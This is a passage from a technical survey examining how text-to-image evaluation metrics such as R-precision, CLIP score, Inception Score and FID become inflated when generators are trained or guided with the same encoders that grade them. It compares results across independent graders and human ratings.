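| Compared with the human scores | Birds, colour | Birds, shape | Flowers, colour | Flowers, shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMSM | 0.122 | 0.017 | 0.046 | 0.088 |
| CLIP | 0.126 | 0.081 | 0.315 | 0.070 |
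| Another person | 0.589 | 0.401 | 0.587 | 0.370 |

CLIP has a clear advantage only on flower colours. Each column is based on about 200 images, so each correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.07 either way. The two encoders are practically equal on bird colours, CLIP's lead on bird shapes is within the uncertainty, and DAMSM is slightly ahead on flower shapes. CLIP also picked the same caption as the judges more often on flower colours, 65% of the time compared with 52% for DAMSM. In the other columns, both agreed with the judges between 48% and 56% of the time, which is close to chance. Park and colleagues acknowledge that both metrics are far from perfect.

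The task was also harder than R-precision. The two captions often differed in a single adjective, such as "orange" or "purple" for a bill, whereas the 99 wrong captions in R-precision are random. An encoder could fail to tell such similar captions apart and still do reasonably well at R-precision.

All the images came from DM-GAN, so the study doesn't directly test how the generators rank. The workers did not judge whether ControlGAN's flowers or DF-GAN's matched their captions better, which is the judgement needed to settle the disagreement between DAMSM and CLIP. Using DM-GAN may also have put DAMSM at a disadvantage, because training had already pushed these images towards high DAMSM scores, and the remaining differences may reflect quality less than they would in images from DF-GAN. The case for CLIP in this comparison therefore rests mainly on its absence from the generators' training,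 an advantage it lost when later generators were trained with it.

### Generated images that score above photographs

R-precision was already scoring generated images above real photographs before anyone replaced DAMSM. In *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter (2019) computed it for real COCO photographs and their human-written captions. The photographs were matched to their own captions 68.58% of the time. Eight generators scored between 74.52% and 91.87%, with DM-GAN highest, although none could produce a scene that a person would mistake for a photograph.

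Hinz and colleagues suspected overfitting because the encoders that compute the score were also used in training. They also noticed that the generators had apparently learned to make images very white for captions with "snow", very blue for "surf" or "beach", and very green for "grass". A strong background colour is often enough to distinguish the right caption from 99 random ones. In a real photograph, a person or an animal may cover most of the background, which makes the caption harder to retrieve.

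One of their experiments supports this explanation. Their generator, OP-GAN, has separate pathways that draw the individual objects. When they switched these off, it produced only backgrounds, and its R-precision fell from about 89% to 72.71%, which is still higher than the score of the photographs.

Dinh and colleagues repeated the comparison on COCO with both encoders. They also asked 40 people to rate images for 50 captions, judging how plausible each image was given its caption and how natural it looked. The human scores run up to 100:

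| Source of the images | R-precision with DAMSM | R-precision with CLIP | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackGAN | 72.03% | 38.46% | 28.45 |
| AttnGAN | 83.76% | 50.92% | 37.40 |
| DM-GAN | 92.23% | 65.91% | 41.47 |
| CPGAN | 93.59% | 70.36% | 43.73 |
| AttnGAN++ | 96.39% | 73.37% | 45.01 |
| Real photographs | 67.35% | 83.65% | 99.82 |

The photographs rank last under DAMSM but first under both CLIP and human judgment. A score that places obviously unreal images above photographs is flawed, but the table suggests that training against DAMSM is not the only reason. StackGAN also scores higher than the photographs, although it predates DAMSM and could not have trained with it. DAMSM evidently underrates real scenes, or overrates simple ones, even when the generator was not optimised for it.

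The five generators, by contrast, rank in the same order in all three columns. If the loss had only inflated scores, AttnGAN would not be expected to beat StackGAN when scored by CLIP or by people. Its lead over StackGAN is 11.7 points with DAMSM and 12.5 with CLIP, so the gain in points shows no inflation. Points near 100% are harder to gain, however, and the odds of success rise more with DAMSM than with CLIP. Between StackGAN and AttnGAN, they double with DAMSM and rise by a factor of 1.7 with CLIP. Between StackGAN and AttnGAN++, a version of AttnGAN that Dinh and colleagues improved by stabilising its discriminators, they rise tenfold with DAMSM and about fourfold with CLIP. The data therefore fit a large real improvement plus some inflation, whose size depends on the scale used.

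The control from the flower experiment also gives a different result on COCO. On a smaller sample of captions, DF-GAN still trails AttnGAN when scored with CLIP (42.44% against 50.56%), despite a much better FID (21.05 against 36.90). AttnGAN does seem to follow the captions more closely on these more complex scenes, whether because of the DAMSM loss or because of its attention to individual words.

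Hinz and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger study. They showed 200 participants 5,000 captions, each with five generated images, and asked which image fitted best. OP-GAN won 25.2% of the comparisons, DM-GAN 22.4%, Obj-GAN 21.0%, AttnGAN 16.8% and an AttnGAN with an added object pathway 14.7%. R-precision produces the same order, except that DM-GAN ranks above OP-GAN. A score can therefore rank generators fairly well even when it overrates all of them by a wide margin. The ranking becomes unreliable when only some of the generators were trained with the scorer, as with ControlGAN and DF-GAN.

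### A shared object detector and a shared image classifier

Because R-precision rewarded backgrounds, Hinz and colleagues designed Semantic Object Accuracy to check for objects. They selected COCO captions that mention one of 80 kinds of object, generated images from them, and ran the detector YOLO-v3 to see whether it found the object. The class average is the mean of the detection rates for the 80 kinds. They pointed out that the detector took no part in training, so generators could not easily overfit to it.

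This did not hold for CPGAN, whose implementation, as noted earlier, uses the same pretrained YOLO-v3. Dinh and colleagues recomputed the class average with another detector, Mask R-CNN:

| Source of the images | With YOLO-v3 | With Mask R-CNN | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackGAN | 21.09% | 31.34% | +10.25 |
| AttnGAN | 25.88% | 47.26% | +21.38 |
| DM-GAN | 33.44% | 55.40% | +21.96 |
| AttnGAN++ | 48.33% | 67.52% | +19.19 |
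| CPGAN | 77.02% | 82.25% | +5.23 |
| Real photographs | 74.97% | 89.98% | +15.01 |

CPGAN scores higher than the photographs with YOLO-v3 but almost 8 points lower with Mask R-CNN. The photographs are a good control because their YOLO-v3 score is close to CPGAN's, so differences in scale matter little. Switching from YOLO-v3 to Mask R-CNN raises the photographs' score by 15 points and CPGAN's by 5, which puts CPGAN's inflation at roughly 10 points. The same calculation gives about 8 points when every image, rather than every kind of object, is weighted equally.

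CPGAN still leads the other generators by a wide margin with Mask R-CNN. Dinh and colleagues attribute this lead to its explicit use of object information during training, so here too the sharing accompanied a real improvement. People still rated AttnGAN++'s pictures slightly higher overall. Mask R-CNN may also miss some errors. Hinz and colleagues observed that detectors of this general type rely heavily on texture, and that YOLO-v3 would accept a shapeless blob with black and white stripes as a zebra. If Mask R-CNN makes the same mistake, the comparison understates the inflation.

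DAMSM is also linked to the Inception Score because it contains Inception-v3. To lower the DAMSM loss, the generator has to change its images in ways that alter Inception's features, and the Inception Score comes from a classifier that uses the same kind of features. Liang, Pei and Lu (2022), in *Layout-Bridging Text-to-Image Synthesis*, considered the bias substantial enough to report their generator's Inception Score both with and without the DAMSM loss. They also computed R-precision with CLIP throughout.

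AttnGAN's original results are compatible with such a bias. On birds, where the Inception Score uses a classifier fine-tuned on bird species, AttnGAN raised the best published score from 3.82 to 4.36. On COCO, where researchers normally use the ImageNet version of Inception that DAMSM also contains, the best score rose from 9.58 to 25.89. AttnGAN also introduced word-level attention and used a DAMSM weight ten times higher on COCO, so the shared classifier is only one possible reason for the larger increase. Dinh and colleagues' correction of the classifier's confidence had fixed the Inception Score on birds, but with the same correction on COCO, CPGAN (59.64) and AttnGAN++ (54.63) still scored higher than real photographs (51.25).

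## CLIP used to steer generation and to grade it

CLIP could expose inflated DAMSM scores because it was not used to train the GANs it graded. In 2021 artists and researchers began to steer generators with CLIP's gradient, and some then reported CLIP scores for the results.

### How CLIP guidance changes an image

CLIP guidance shifts the mean $\mu$ that a diffusion model predicts for its next, slightly less noisy image. The rule in *GLIDE* is the classifier rule given earlier, with the image's similarity to the caption in place of a label's log-probability:

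$$\hat\mu=\mu+s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the current noisy image, $c$ the caption, $f$ and $g$ CLIP's image and text encoders, and $s$ the guidance scale.

The gradient has one slope for every colour value of every pixel. Suppose the model predicts a mean of 0.50 and a variance of 0.01 for one value, and the slope is 3. With $s=2$, the mean moves to 0.56. If the slope were 0, the mean would stay at 0.50. These shifts add up over the 250 steps the developers used for each image they evaluated.

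The public CLIP was trained on clean images, whereas $x_t$ is mostly noise in the early steps. *GLIDE* hypothesises that these noisy images are too unlike CLIP's training data for its gradient to be useful. Artists had made recognisable pictures with the public CLIP, but usually only with workarounds such as extra losses and randomly altered copies of the image. *GLIDE* instead trained new CLIP models on noisy images, using the same matching task as the original. When one of these models guided an ImageNet diffusion model, the pictures looked as good as or better than those from a popular program built on the public CLIP, without the workarounds. The comparison was made by eye, and the two set-ups also differed in resolution.

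One CLIP model steered image generation and another graded the results. The steering model was a ViT-L that worked on 64 × 64 pixel images, and half of its main training data came from the original CLIP's dataset. The grading model was the public ViT-B/16. The two models used the same formula and shared some training data, but had different weights.

### Human raters against the CLIP score

The developers compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance, which needs no scorer, by varying the strength of both on COCO captions. Classifier-free guidance gave the better trade-off between FID and Inception Score at nearly every setting. CLIP guidance gave the better trade-off between FID and CLIP score, because it could raise the CLIP score much further. The developers hypothesised that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples for the grading CLIP, which are inputs with changes that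 people barely notice but that strongly affect a network's output.

To check whether the higher CLIP score meant better images, they showed people pairs of images and asked which one matched the caption better or looked more photorealistic. They first found the guidance scale that raters liked best for each method, then compared the methods at those scales, with 1,000 comparisons for each question. They converted the answers into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a lead of $D$ points means an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$:

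| Guidance | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

By these ratings, classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance 71% of the time on photorealism and 62% of the time on caption match. The CLIP score is supposed to measure caption match, so it was favouring the wrong method. But some of the rise in the CLIP score was a real improvement, since CLIP guidance would beat no guidance 69% of the time on caption match, though only 52% of the time on photorealism.

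Selecting images with CLIP also helped the first DALL-E match captions. At DALL-E's standard sampling temperature, raters thought *GLIDE*'s images matched the caption better than DALL-E's 83% of the time. This fell to 71% when CLIP picked the best of DALL-E's candidates. The selection made little difference to photorealism, on which raters preferred *GLIDE* 91% of the time without it and 89% with it. At a lower temperature, DALL-E did slightly worse on photorealism with the selection.

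The ratings show that the CLIP score overrates guided images, but I wouldn't call them proof of adversarial examples.

CLIP guidance may exaggerate plainly visible features that CLIP scores too highly, which would produce the same disagreement. The raters also saw images that another model had enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels, whereas the CLIP scores came from the 64 × 64 versions. If the adversarial explanation is right, the harmful patterns carried over from one CLIP model to another of a different size and resolution. A second CLIP model would then be a poor held-out scorer, because its errors would correlate with those of the first.

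### Text-to-3D scenes graded by a different CLIP

*Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields* (Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a change of grader matters for generated 3D objects. Its method made the objects from captions without any 3D training data. It represented each object as a neural radiance field, a small network that gives a colour and a density for any point in space. A renderer combines these values along each pixel's line of sight to produce an image.

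For each caption, they started a new field, rendered it from a random camera position and adjusted its weights to raise CLIP's similarity between the view and the caption. In their main experiments, they repeated the rendering and adjustment 10,000 times per caption. The gradient passed through CLIP and the renderer to the field's roughly 280,000 weights. Training on real images had helped keep the output of *GLIDE*'s diffusion model realistic, but a radiance field starts without any such training.

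With the CLIP loss alone, the fields filled with half-transparent floating matter. The textures reflected the caption, but the shapes were unrealistic. Jain and colleagues constrained the optimiser by keeping most of the space transparent, varying the background and confining the object to a box. Together with a better network, these constraints raised the score from 31.4% to 59.8%, as measured by a different CLIP model that had not steered the scenes.

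The score was R-precision with CLIP's encoders, as in Park and colleagues' benchmark, for 153 COCO captions and a camera angle not used in training. Jain and colleagues tried three models in both roles. CLIP B/32 and CLIP B/16 are siblings that divide the image into patches of different sizes, and LiT B/32 learned the same matching task from a separate set of 3.6 billion captioned images. The diagonal of the table, in bold, shows the scores when one model did both jobs:

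| Scene optimised with | Graded by CLIP B/32 | Graded by CLIP B/16 | Graded by LiT B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | **86.6%** | 74.2% | 42.8% |
| CLIP B/16 | 59.8% | **93.5%** | 35.6% |
| LiT B/32 | 59.5% | 66.7% | **88.9%** |
| Real photographs | 77.1% | 79.1% | 75.2% |

The scenes outscored the photographs whenever the same model optimised and graded them, and scored lower than the photographs whenever the models differed. Scenes made with CLIP B/16, for example, scored 14 points above the photographs with CLIP B/16 as the grader and 17 points below them with CLIP B/32, a swing of 32 points before rounding. Across all six changes of grader, the swing ranged from 14 to 54 points. The new camera angle did not prevent this. Jain and colleagues marked the scores from matching models as overfit and used different models for optimising and grading in their main results.

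It is less clear whether the two CLIP models share errors. Scores for scenes made with either CLIP model drop most when LiT grades them, which would fit shared errors. But LiT expects larger images than the CLIP models do, and the renderings were small, so it may just give lower scores here. CLIP B/32 gives almost the same score to scenes made with CLIP B/16 (59.8%) and with LiT (59.5%), which suggests that it doesn't favor CLIP B/16's scenes. However, Jain and colleagues found the LiT scenes the most detailed, and suggested that CLIP B/32 might not score them higher because it was trained on the same data as CLIP B/16.

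*DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) removed CLIP from the optimisation. It rendered a view of the radiance field, added noise to it and had the image generator Imagen predict that noise from the noisy view and the caption. The difference between the predicted and the actual noise shows how the pixels should change to look more like an image Imagen would produce, and DreamFusion used this correction to update the field. Imagen encodes its prompts with the language model T5, so CLIP did not steer the scenes indirectly either.

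For comparison, they rebuilt Dream Fields with their own 3D representation and optimised it with CLIP B/16. They graded ordinary colour views and also textureless ones, in which every surface is white and only the shading reveals the shape:

| Source of the views | CLIP B/16, colour | CLIP B/32, colour | CLIP B/32, textureless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream Fields, rebuilt | 99.9% | 78.6% | 1.3% |
| DreamFusion | 77.5% | 75.1% | 42.5% |
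| Real photographs | 79.1% | 77.1% | not applicable |

Changing the grader from CLIP B/16 to CLIP B/32 lowers the rebuilt Dream Fields' score by 21 points, but it still scores slightly higher than the photographs. Its textureless views score at about chance level. Poole and colleagues considered the comparison unfair to DreamFusion even with a different CLIP model as the grader, because the other methods had used CLIP in training.

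The gap on textureless views has another cause, however. DreamFusion's optimisation includes such views, so its scenes were already optimised on the kind of image this test uses. Poole and colleagues also tried a simpler version of DreamFusion without textureless views, lighting or prompts adapted to the camera angle. On unlit colour views it got the highest CLIP score of all the versions, yet one of its bulldogs had several faces on nearly flat geometry. CLIP had not steered that version either, so a badly shaped object can score high without any gaming, because the metric is insensitive to shape.

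### Pixel changes that reverse the ranking

An adversarial explanation requires that tiny changes to an image can greatly change CLIP's similarity score. Ganz and Elad (2024) measured the size of this effect in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, using TEdBench, a benchmark of photographs with requested edits. They compared the cosine similarity to the requested text for edits made by the program Imagic, for the unedited photographs and for pure noise.

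They then searched for small perturbations that would lower the score of the edits and raise the other two. No colour value could change by more than 2 of its 255 levels. They ran the test on the usual CLIP ViT-B/32 and on CLIP-JEM, their more robust variant:

| Image | CLIP | CLIP, perturbed | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagic edit | 0.3031 | 0.2053 | 0.2016 | 0.1951 |
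| Unedited photograph | 0.2740 | 0.3547 | 0.1811 | 0.1866 |
| Noise | 0.2033 | 0.3037 | 0.0905 | 0.0959 |

With ordinary CLIP, the perturbed photographs and even the perturbed noise score far above the perturbed edits, partly because the perturbation lowers the edits' scores. Compared with the untouched edits, the perturbed noise scores about the same (0.3037 against 0.3031), but the perturbed photographs still score much higher. Making the requested edit raises the similarity by 0.029, whereas a nearly invisible perturbation of the unedited photograph raises it by 0.081.

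This was a deliberate search, so it shows what following CLIP's gradient can produce, but not how often guidance produces it. In an experiment closer to ordinary use, Ganz and Elad ran CLIPDraw, a program that adjusts curves to match a text, without the randomly altered copies of the drawing that normally stabilise it. With ordinary CLIP, it made drawings that got high match percentages but looked little like what the text described, though they showed only a few examples.

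CLIP-JEM keeps CLIP's text encoder frozen and retrains its image encoder on two kinds of difficult image. The first kind are real photographs with small perturbations that lower their similarity to the caption. The encoder learns to match these photographs to their captions despite the perturbations. The second kind are images that game the encoder, made from random noise by following the encoder's own gradient towards a caption for 50 steps. The encoder learns to give these images a low similarity to the caption.

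CLIP-JEM still ranks all three kinds of image correctly after the perturbation. Its margin between edits and unedited photographs shrinks from 0.0205 to 0.0085, though, and a larger perturbation might reverse their order. When Ganz and Elad added visible damage by blending random noise into the edits, CLIP-JEM's score fell, as it should, while ordinary CLIP's score rose at first.

CLIP-JEM's greater robustness doesn't make it, or ordinary CLIP, a neutral scorer of images that CLIP-JEM helped to produce. Ganz and Elad also used CLIP-JEM as a generator, following its gradient from random noise to a finished image, and graded the results with a CLIP ViT-B/32. The version they built from a ViT-B/32 got a similarity of 34.5, the highest they reported for any generator, despite a poor FID of 68.3. Their largest version, built from a different kind of network, got 33.5 with an FID of 23.4. The ViT-B/32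 version probably benefited from being closely related to the grader, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

Results on a benchmark of complex prompts are similar. The benchmark uses CLIP to grade non-spatial relations, such as one person speaking to another, and the ViT-B/32 version ranked first in that category, scoring 0.334 against 0.313 for Stable Diffusion 2. It ranked last on spatial relations, which an object detector grades, scoring 0.026 against Stable Diffusion 2's 0.134. Some of this difference must come from CLIP's known difficulty with spatial relations, which a generator built from CLIP would inherit.

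### When CLIP only reads the prompt

Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder to encode the prompt, but no gradient from a CLIP score steers the image. Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023), in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, state that using this encoder still biases CLIP-based scores towards the model's images. In their tests on COCO, R-precision was 92.78% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 83.54% for real photographs. They attribute the difference to the shared encoder but ran no control. They also don't say which CLIP model they used for scoring. CLIP comes in several sizes, each with its own text encoder, so the scorer may share only its training data with the prompt encoder.

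Using CLIP both to steer generation and to grade it can inflate scores without any gradient, because the generator and the score share CLIP's blind spots. Suppose CLIP's text encoder gives nearly the same vector to "a cat on a dog" and "a dog on a cat". The generator then has little information about which arrangement to draw and will often draw the wrong one. The score doesn't reflect the mistake because it compares the image with the same ambiguous vector. This can explain why CLIP rates an image higher than a human would, but it can't easily explain why generated images would outscore photographs, since a photograph of the right arrangement would match the ambiguous vector equally well.

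CLIP and Stable Diffusion both learned from captioned images on the web, which could raise the score. Both may link a word to the same typical look, like the very blue "surf" images that Hinz and colleagues noticed, so a generated image may fit the caption better than a less typical photograph. But this would happen with any prompt encoder, so it wouldn't support the claim about sharing one.

Classifier-free guidance is another possible cause. It strengthens whatever the generator associates with the prompt, and Segalis and colleagues used it at a scale of 7.5. In *GLIDE*'s experiments, increasing the scale also raised the CLIP score, even though this kind of guidance doesn't use CLIP's gradient.

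Segalis and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that the shared encoder is the main cause. Stable Diffusion's images also beat real photographs on the Inception Score, which doesn't use CLIP, so generated images can evidently outscore photographs for other reasons.

A second clue comes from retraining. To improve Stable Diffusion, Segalis and colleagues retrained its denoising network, its text encoder or both, using either the original web captions or more accurate machine-written ones. The table gives the R-precision of each version:

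| Part retrained | Web captions | Machine-written captions |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 91.89% | 92.76% |
| Text encoder | 91.34% | 92.48% |
| Both | 91.32% | 93.80% |

If a close match between the prompt encoder and the scorer inflates the score, changing the prompt encoder should lower it. Retraining only the text encoder gives a score 0.3 to 0.6 points lower than retraining only the denoising network. But every version scores at least 7 points higher than the photographs, and one with a retrained encoder scores highest. These results are only weak evidence against a large effect, because the retrained encoder started from CLIP's weights and may have kept most of its blind spots.

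Human ratings confirm that the score is too high, whatever the cause. Raters found that only 29.3% of the original model's images for COCO prompts followed the prompt fully and had no major deformities. With the machine-written captions, that share rose to 48.1%, while R-precision rose by only one point. With the web captions, it rose to 33.4%, while R-precision fell by 1.5 points. The model that people rated had trained for four times as many steps as the one scored with R-precision, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.

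Measuring the effect of the prompt encoder would require two generators with the same design and training data, one that encodes prompts with CLIP and one that uses an unrelated encoder such as T5. If human raters found that both followed their prompts equally well, any gap between their CLIP scores would be the bias. Comparing Stable Diffusion with Imagen wouldn't isolate this bias, because the models differ in much more than the encoder.

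## Image-classifier features in training and in the Inception Score and FID

The Inception Score and FID normally depend on the same network, the image classifier Inception-v3. For years, model development mostly favored these two scores indirectly. Researchers chose settings by watching FID, or trained against a network that contained Inception, as AttnGAN did with DAMSM. In 2026 it became practical to use FID itself as a training loss. Scoring the resulting generators with other encoders shows how much of the improvement in FID also appears with those encoders.

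### Better scores without better images

In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) adjusted images to raise the Inception Score directly. Following the classifier's gradient can make its labels confident for each image and evenly spread across classes without producing recognisable objects. Their images scored about 900 out of a possible 1,000 but looked nothing like photographs.

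A whole generator can have the same fault. In tests by Dinh and colleagues, the generator that made unrealistic birds beat AttnGAN++ on the Inception Score. The classifier was right more often than its probabilities implied, so Dinh and colleagues divided its raw class scores by 0.598 before converting them to probabilities. With two labels, this would change a split of 73% to 27% into one of 84% to 16%. The correction moved the unrealistic generator from first place to seventh among nine, but its corrected score of 13.05 was still above the 12.69 of StackGAN++, an ordinary text-to-image GAN, so calibration removed only part of the fault.

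FID can be lowered by selecting which generated images to include, without changing any of them. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that a single linear layer turns Inception's 2,048 features into its scores for the ImageNet classes, so the features are specialised for telling those classes apart. The researchers generated more images than they needed and kept a subset whose predicted classes followed the same distribution as those of the real photographs. This lowered FID considerably. The classes did not have to fit the subject. For portraits, labels such as "bow tie" and "seat belt" mattered much more than the faces.

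They then looked at GANs whose discriminator takes its features from a network trained on ImageNet. Such a discriminator pushes the generator towards the same class statistics, and part of the improvement in FID did not reflect better images.

### The Fréchet distance as a loss

Every operation in the FID formula is differentiable, so a gradient can pass from FID to the generator. But estimating FID reliably requires far more images than a training step can handle. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, by Yang, Geng and colleagues, introduces FD-loss to get around this problem.

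Researchers usually compute FID from 50,000 generated images, whereas a large training batch has about 1,000. With 2,048 features, the covariance matrix describes variation in 2,048 independent directions, but a batch of 1,024 images can vary in at most 1,023 of them. The estimate therefore shows no variation in about half of the directions, even if the generator's images vary as much as real ones. The loss then pushes the generator to correct an apparent lack of variation caused by the small sample.

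Yang and colleagues tried this on pMF-B, a generator with 118 million weights that produces an ImageNet picture in a single pass. Its FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84. Passing gradients through 50,000 images at every step would avoid the problem, but it requires too much computation for most set-ups.

FD-loss estimates the distance from many images but passes gradients through only a few of them:

1. Run the real training images through a frozen encoder once, and store the mean and covariance of their features.
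2. Generate 50,000 images with the original generator to get initial statistics for generated images.
3. Generate a new batch of 1,024 images, compute their features and merge them into those statistics.
4. Compute the Fréchet distance between the merged statistics and the stored ones for real images.
5. Pass the gradient back through the 1,024 new images only, update the generator, save the merged statistics and return to step 3.

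The merging can use a queue or a moving average. A queue holds the features of the most recent images, for example the last 50,000, and drops the oldest batch whenever a new one arrives. A moving average needs no stored features. It keeps only the mean feature vector $m$ and a matrix $M$ with the average product of every pair of features. If the new batch has the values $m_b$ and $M_b$, the update is

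$$m\leftarrow\beta m+(1-\beta)\,m_b,\qquad M\leftarrow\beta M+(1-\beta)\,M_b,\qquad C=M-mm^{\top}$$

where $C$ is the covariance that goes into the distance. With $\beta=0.999$, the setting that Yang and colleagues adopted, each new batch counts for 0.1% and the influence of older batches fades gradually.

A longer queue isn't always better, because the older features come from earlier versions of the generator. With Inception as the encoder, pMF-B reached an FID of 1.05 with a queue of 5,000 images, 0.89 with 50,000 and 1.22 with 500,000. The moving average gave the lowest FID, 0.81.

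### How much of the gain other encoders confirm

FD-loss works with any image encoder, so Yang and colleagues could train on one and score with another. Raw Fréchet distances are hard to compare across encoders, however. Real validation images, which are photographs outside the training set, lie at a distance of 56.87 from the training set with the encoder ConvNeXt but only 0.04 with the encoder MAE. They therefore divided the distance of the generated images by that of the validation images:

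$$\text{FDr}_\phi(G)=\frac{\text{FD}_\phi(G,T)}{\text{FD}_\phi(V,T)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder, and $G$, $T$ and $V$ are the generated, training and validation images. The validation images score 1 by definition. A score of 2 means the generated images are twice as far from the training set as the validation images are.

Their summary score is the average FDr over six encoders. Besides Inception, these are ConvNeXt, a more modern convolutional network; DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images; MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images; CLIP; and SigLIP, a similar pair of image and text encoders. The table gives the results for pMF-B after 50 epochs of FD-loss, each epoch being about as many images as ImageNet contains. Bold marks the encoders that took part in training:

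| Trained on | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | **0.48** | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | **0.34** | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | **2.11** | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | **1.11** | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
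| SigLIP | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | **3.61** | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception | **0.53** | 0.95 | 4.99 | 8.66 | **6.83** | 13.75 | 5.95 |
| SigLIP, Inception, MAE | **0.56** | 0.85 | 4.65 | **2.36** | **6.94** | 9.81 | 4.20 |

For each of the five encoders used in training, the generator trained on that encoder alone has the lowest score. Training on Inception lowers the FDr computed with Inception by 76%, and the FDr computed with the other five encoders by between 10% (CLIP) and 38% (MAE). The drops on the other five are evidence that the images really improved, and Yang and colleagues also judged them better than the original generator's. But the improvement is smaller than FID suggests. This generator has the lowest FID in the table, yet Yang and colleagues saw better-formed objects from generators trained on the newer encoders.

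FID can also hide an improvement. Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP alone raises FID from 3.31 to 4.89, 6.42 and 7.71, respectively. Yet all three improve the CLIP score, lowering it by at least 32%, even though it was not used to train any of these generators. SigLIP's effect may partly reflect errors it shares with CLIP, since both encoders learned similar tasks from captioned images. This explains MAE's effect less well, because MAE learned without captions and still lowers the CLIP score by 43%.

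The last row allows a rough split between quality and inflation, because three encoders took part in training and three did not:

| Encoders | Original generator | After training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, MAE, SigLIP (used in training) | 15.6 | 3.3 | 79% |
| ConvNeXt, DINOv2, CLIP (not used) | 11.8 | 5.1 | 57% |
| All six | 13.7 | 4.2 | 69% |

The average falls by 12.3 points on the encoders used in training and by 6.7 points, or 57%, on the others. If the fall on the other encoders reflects better quality, about 54% of the gain on the encoders used in training is real, measured in points. The share is higher if the falls are compared as percentages. A 57% fall would have taken the average on the encoders used in training from 15.6 to 6.8, so only the further drop to 3.3 would be inflation, and about 72% of the gain would be real.

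Half of the encoders in the six-encoder average were used to train this generator, so the average makes the gain look larger than the three unused encoders do. SigLIP and CLIP also dominate the average. They contribute two thirds of the original generator's score, so a change that mainly affects these two text-matching encoders can outweigh changes in the other four. Yang and colleagues chose this combination of training encoders after comparing the variants on the six-encoder average, so the three unused encoders slightly influenced the choice. That matters much less than training against an encoder for thousands of gradient steps, particularly because the chosen combination was also clearly best on CLIP.

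The average was still useful because it showed that outdated features had damaged the generator during training in ways that hardly affected FID. With the queue of 500,000 images, FID improved from the original 3.31 to 1.22, but the six-encoder average worsened from 13.70 to 17.67 and CLIP's FDr from 23.30 to 33.92.

### Lower scores than real photographs

After training on Inception, pMF-B has an FID of 0.81, lower than the 1.68 of real validation images, even though its pictures are not more realistic than photographs. The lower score shows only that the mean and covariance of its pictures' Inception features are closer to those of the training set than the validation images' are.

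Training directly on FID is only one reason some generators get lower FIDs than photographs, just as training on DAMSM was only one reason others got higher R-precision than photographs. RAE-XL and BAR-L, two recent ImageNet generators, were trained without FD-loss and still have FIDs of 1.16 and 1.01, below that of photographs. On the six-encoder average, they score 3.26 and 3.57, while photographs score 1.

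Yang and colleagues also tested how far they could push the Inception-based scores if they ignored how the images looked, optimising pMF-B for those scores with a learning rate 100 times their usual one. The Inception Score rose from 254.6 to 660, compared with 232.2 for photographs, and FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. The images had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, and the six-encoder average worsened from 13.70 to 50.66. Reporting the Inception Score and FID together would not have revealed the problem, since both improved.

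A preference study with 17 participants tested whether people could see the gains from ordinary FD-loss training. In each trial, a participant saw two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. The study collected 2,929 valid votes. All the trained generators had used SigLIP, Inception and MAE together, and participants preferred them to the original generators in each of the three families tested. But participants preferred real photographs to even the best generator, a larger pMF model with an FID of 0.77.

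These votes support the conclusion that much of the gain from the combined encoders is real. The study didn't include generators trained on Inception alone, so the votes don't show how good those are. Grids of nine images also show little about variety, which is part of what the Fréchet distance measures.

### Medical scans as an outside test

A generator's images can also be tested by training another network on them. Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, generated scans from masks that mark the position of organs and tumours. They then trained a second network on the synthetic scans to outline tumours and tested it on real patients' scans. This test used none of the encoders in FD-loss.

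The table shows the Dice score for tumours on two sets of liver CT scans. Dice measures how well the predicted outline overlaps with the true one, from 0% to 100%. Radiology Inception is an Inception network trained on medical scans, BiomedCLIP learned from biomedical images and their captions, and MedDINOv3 learned from abdominal CT:

| Synthetic scans from | LiTS | MCT-LTDiag |
|---|---|---|
| Generator without FD-loss | 46.9% | 60.9% |
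| FD-loss with ordinary Inception | 44.5% | 55.8% |
| FD-loss with radiology Inception | 47.2% | 52.4% |
| FD-loss with BiomedCLIP | 47.7% | 62.9% |
| FD-loss with MedDINOv3 | 52.3% | 64.5% |

Training on ordinary Inception features made the synthetic scans less useful on both datasets. Marshall and colleagues checked that the loss had converged, so training presumably lowered the Inception distance, although they don't report by how much. Radiology Inception gave the worst result on the second dataset, so medical training data alone doesn't explain which encoders help.

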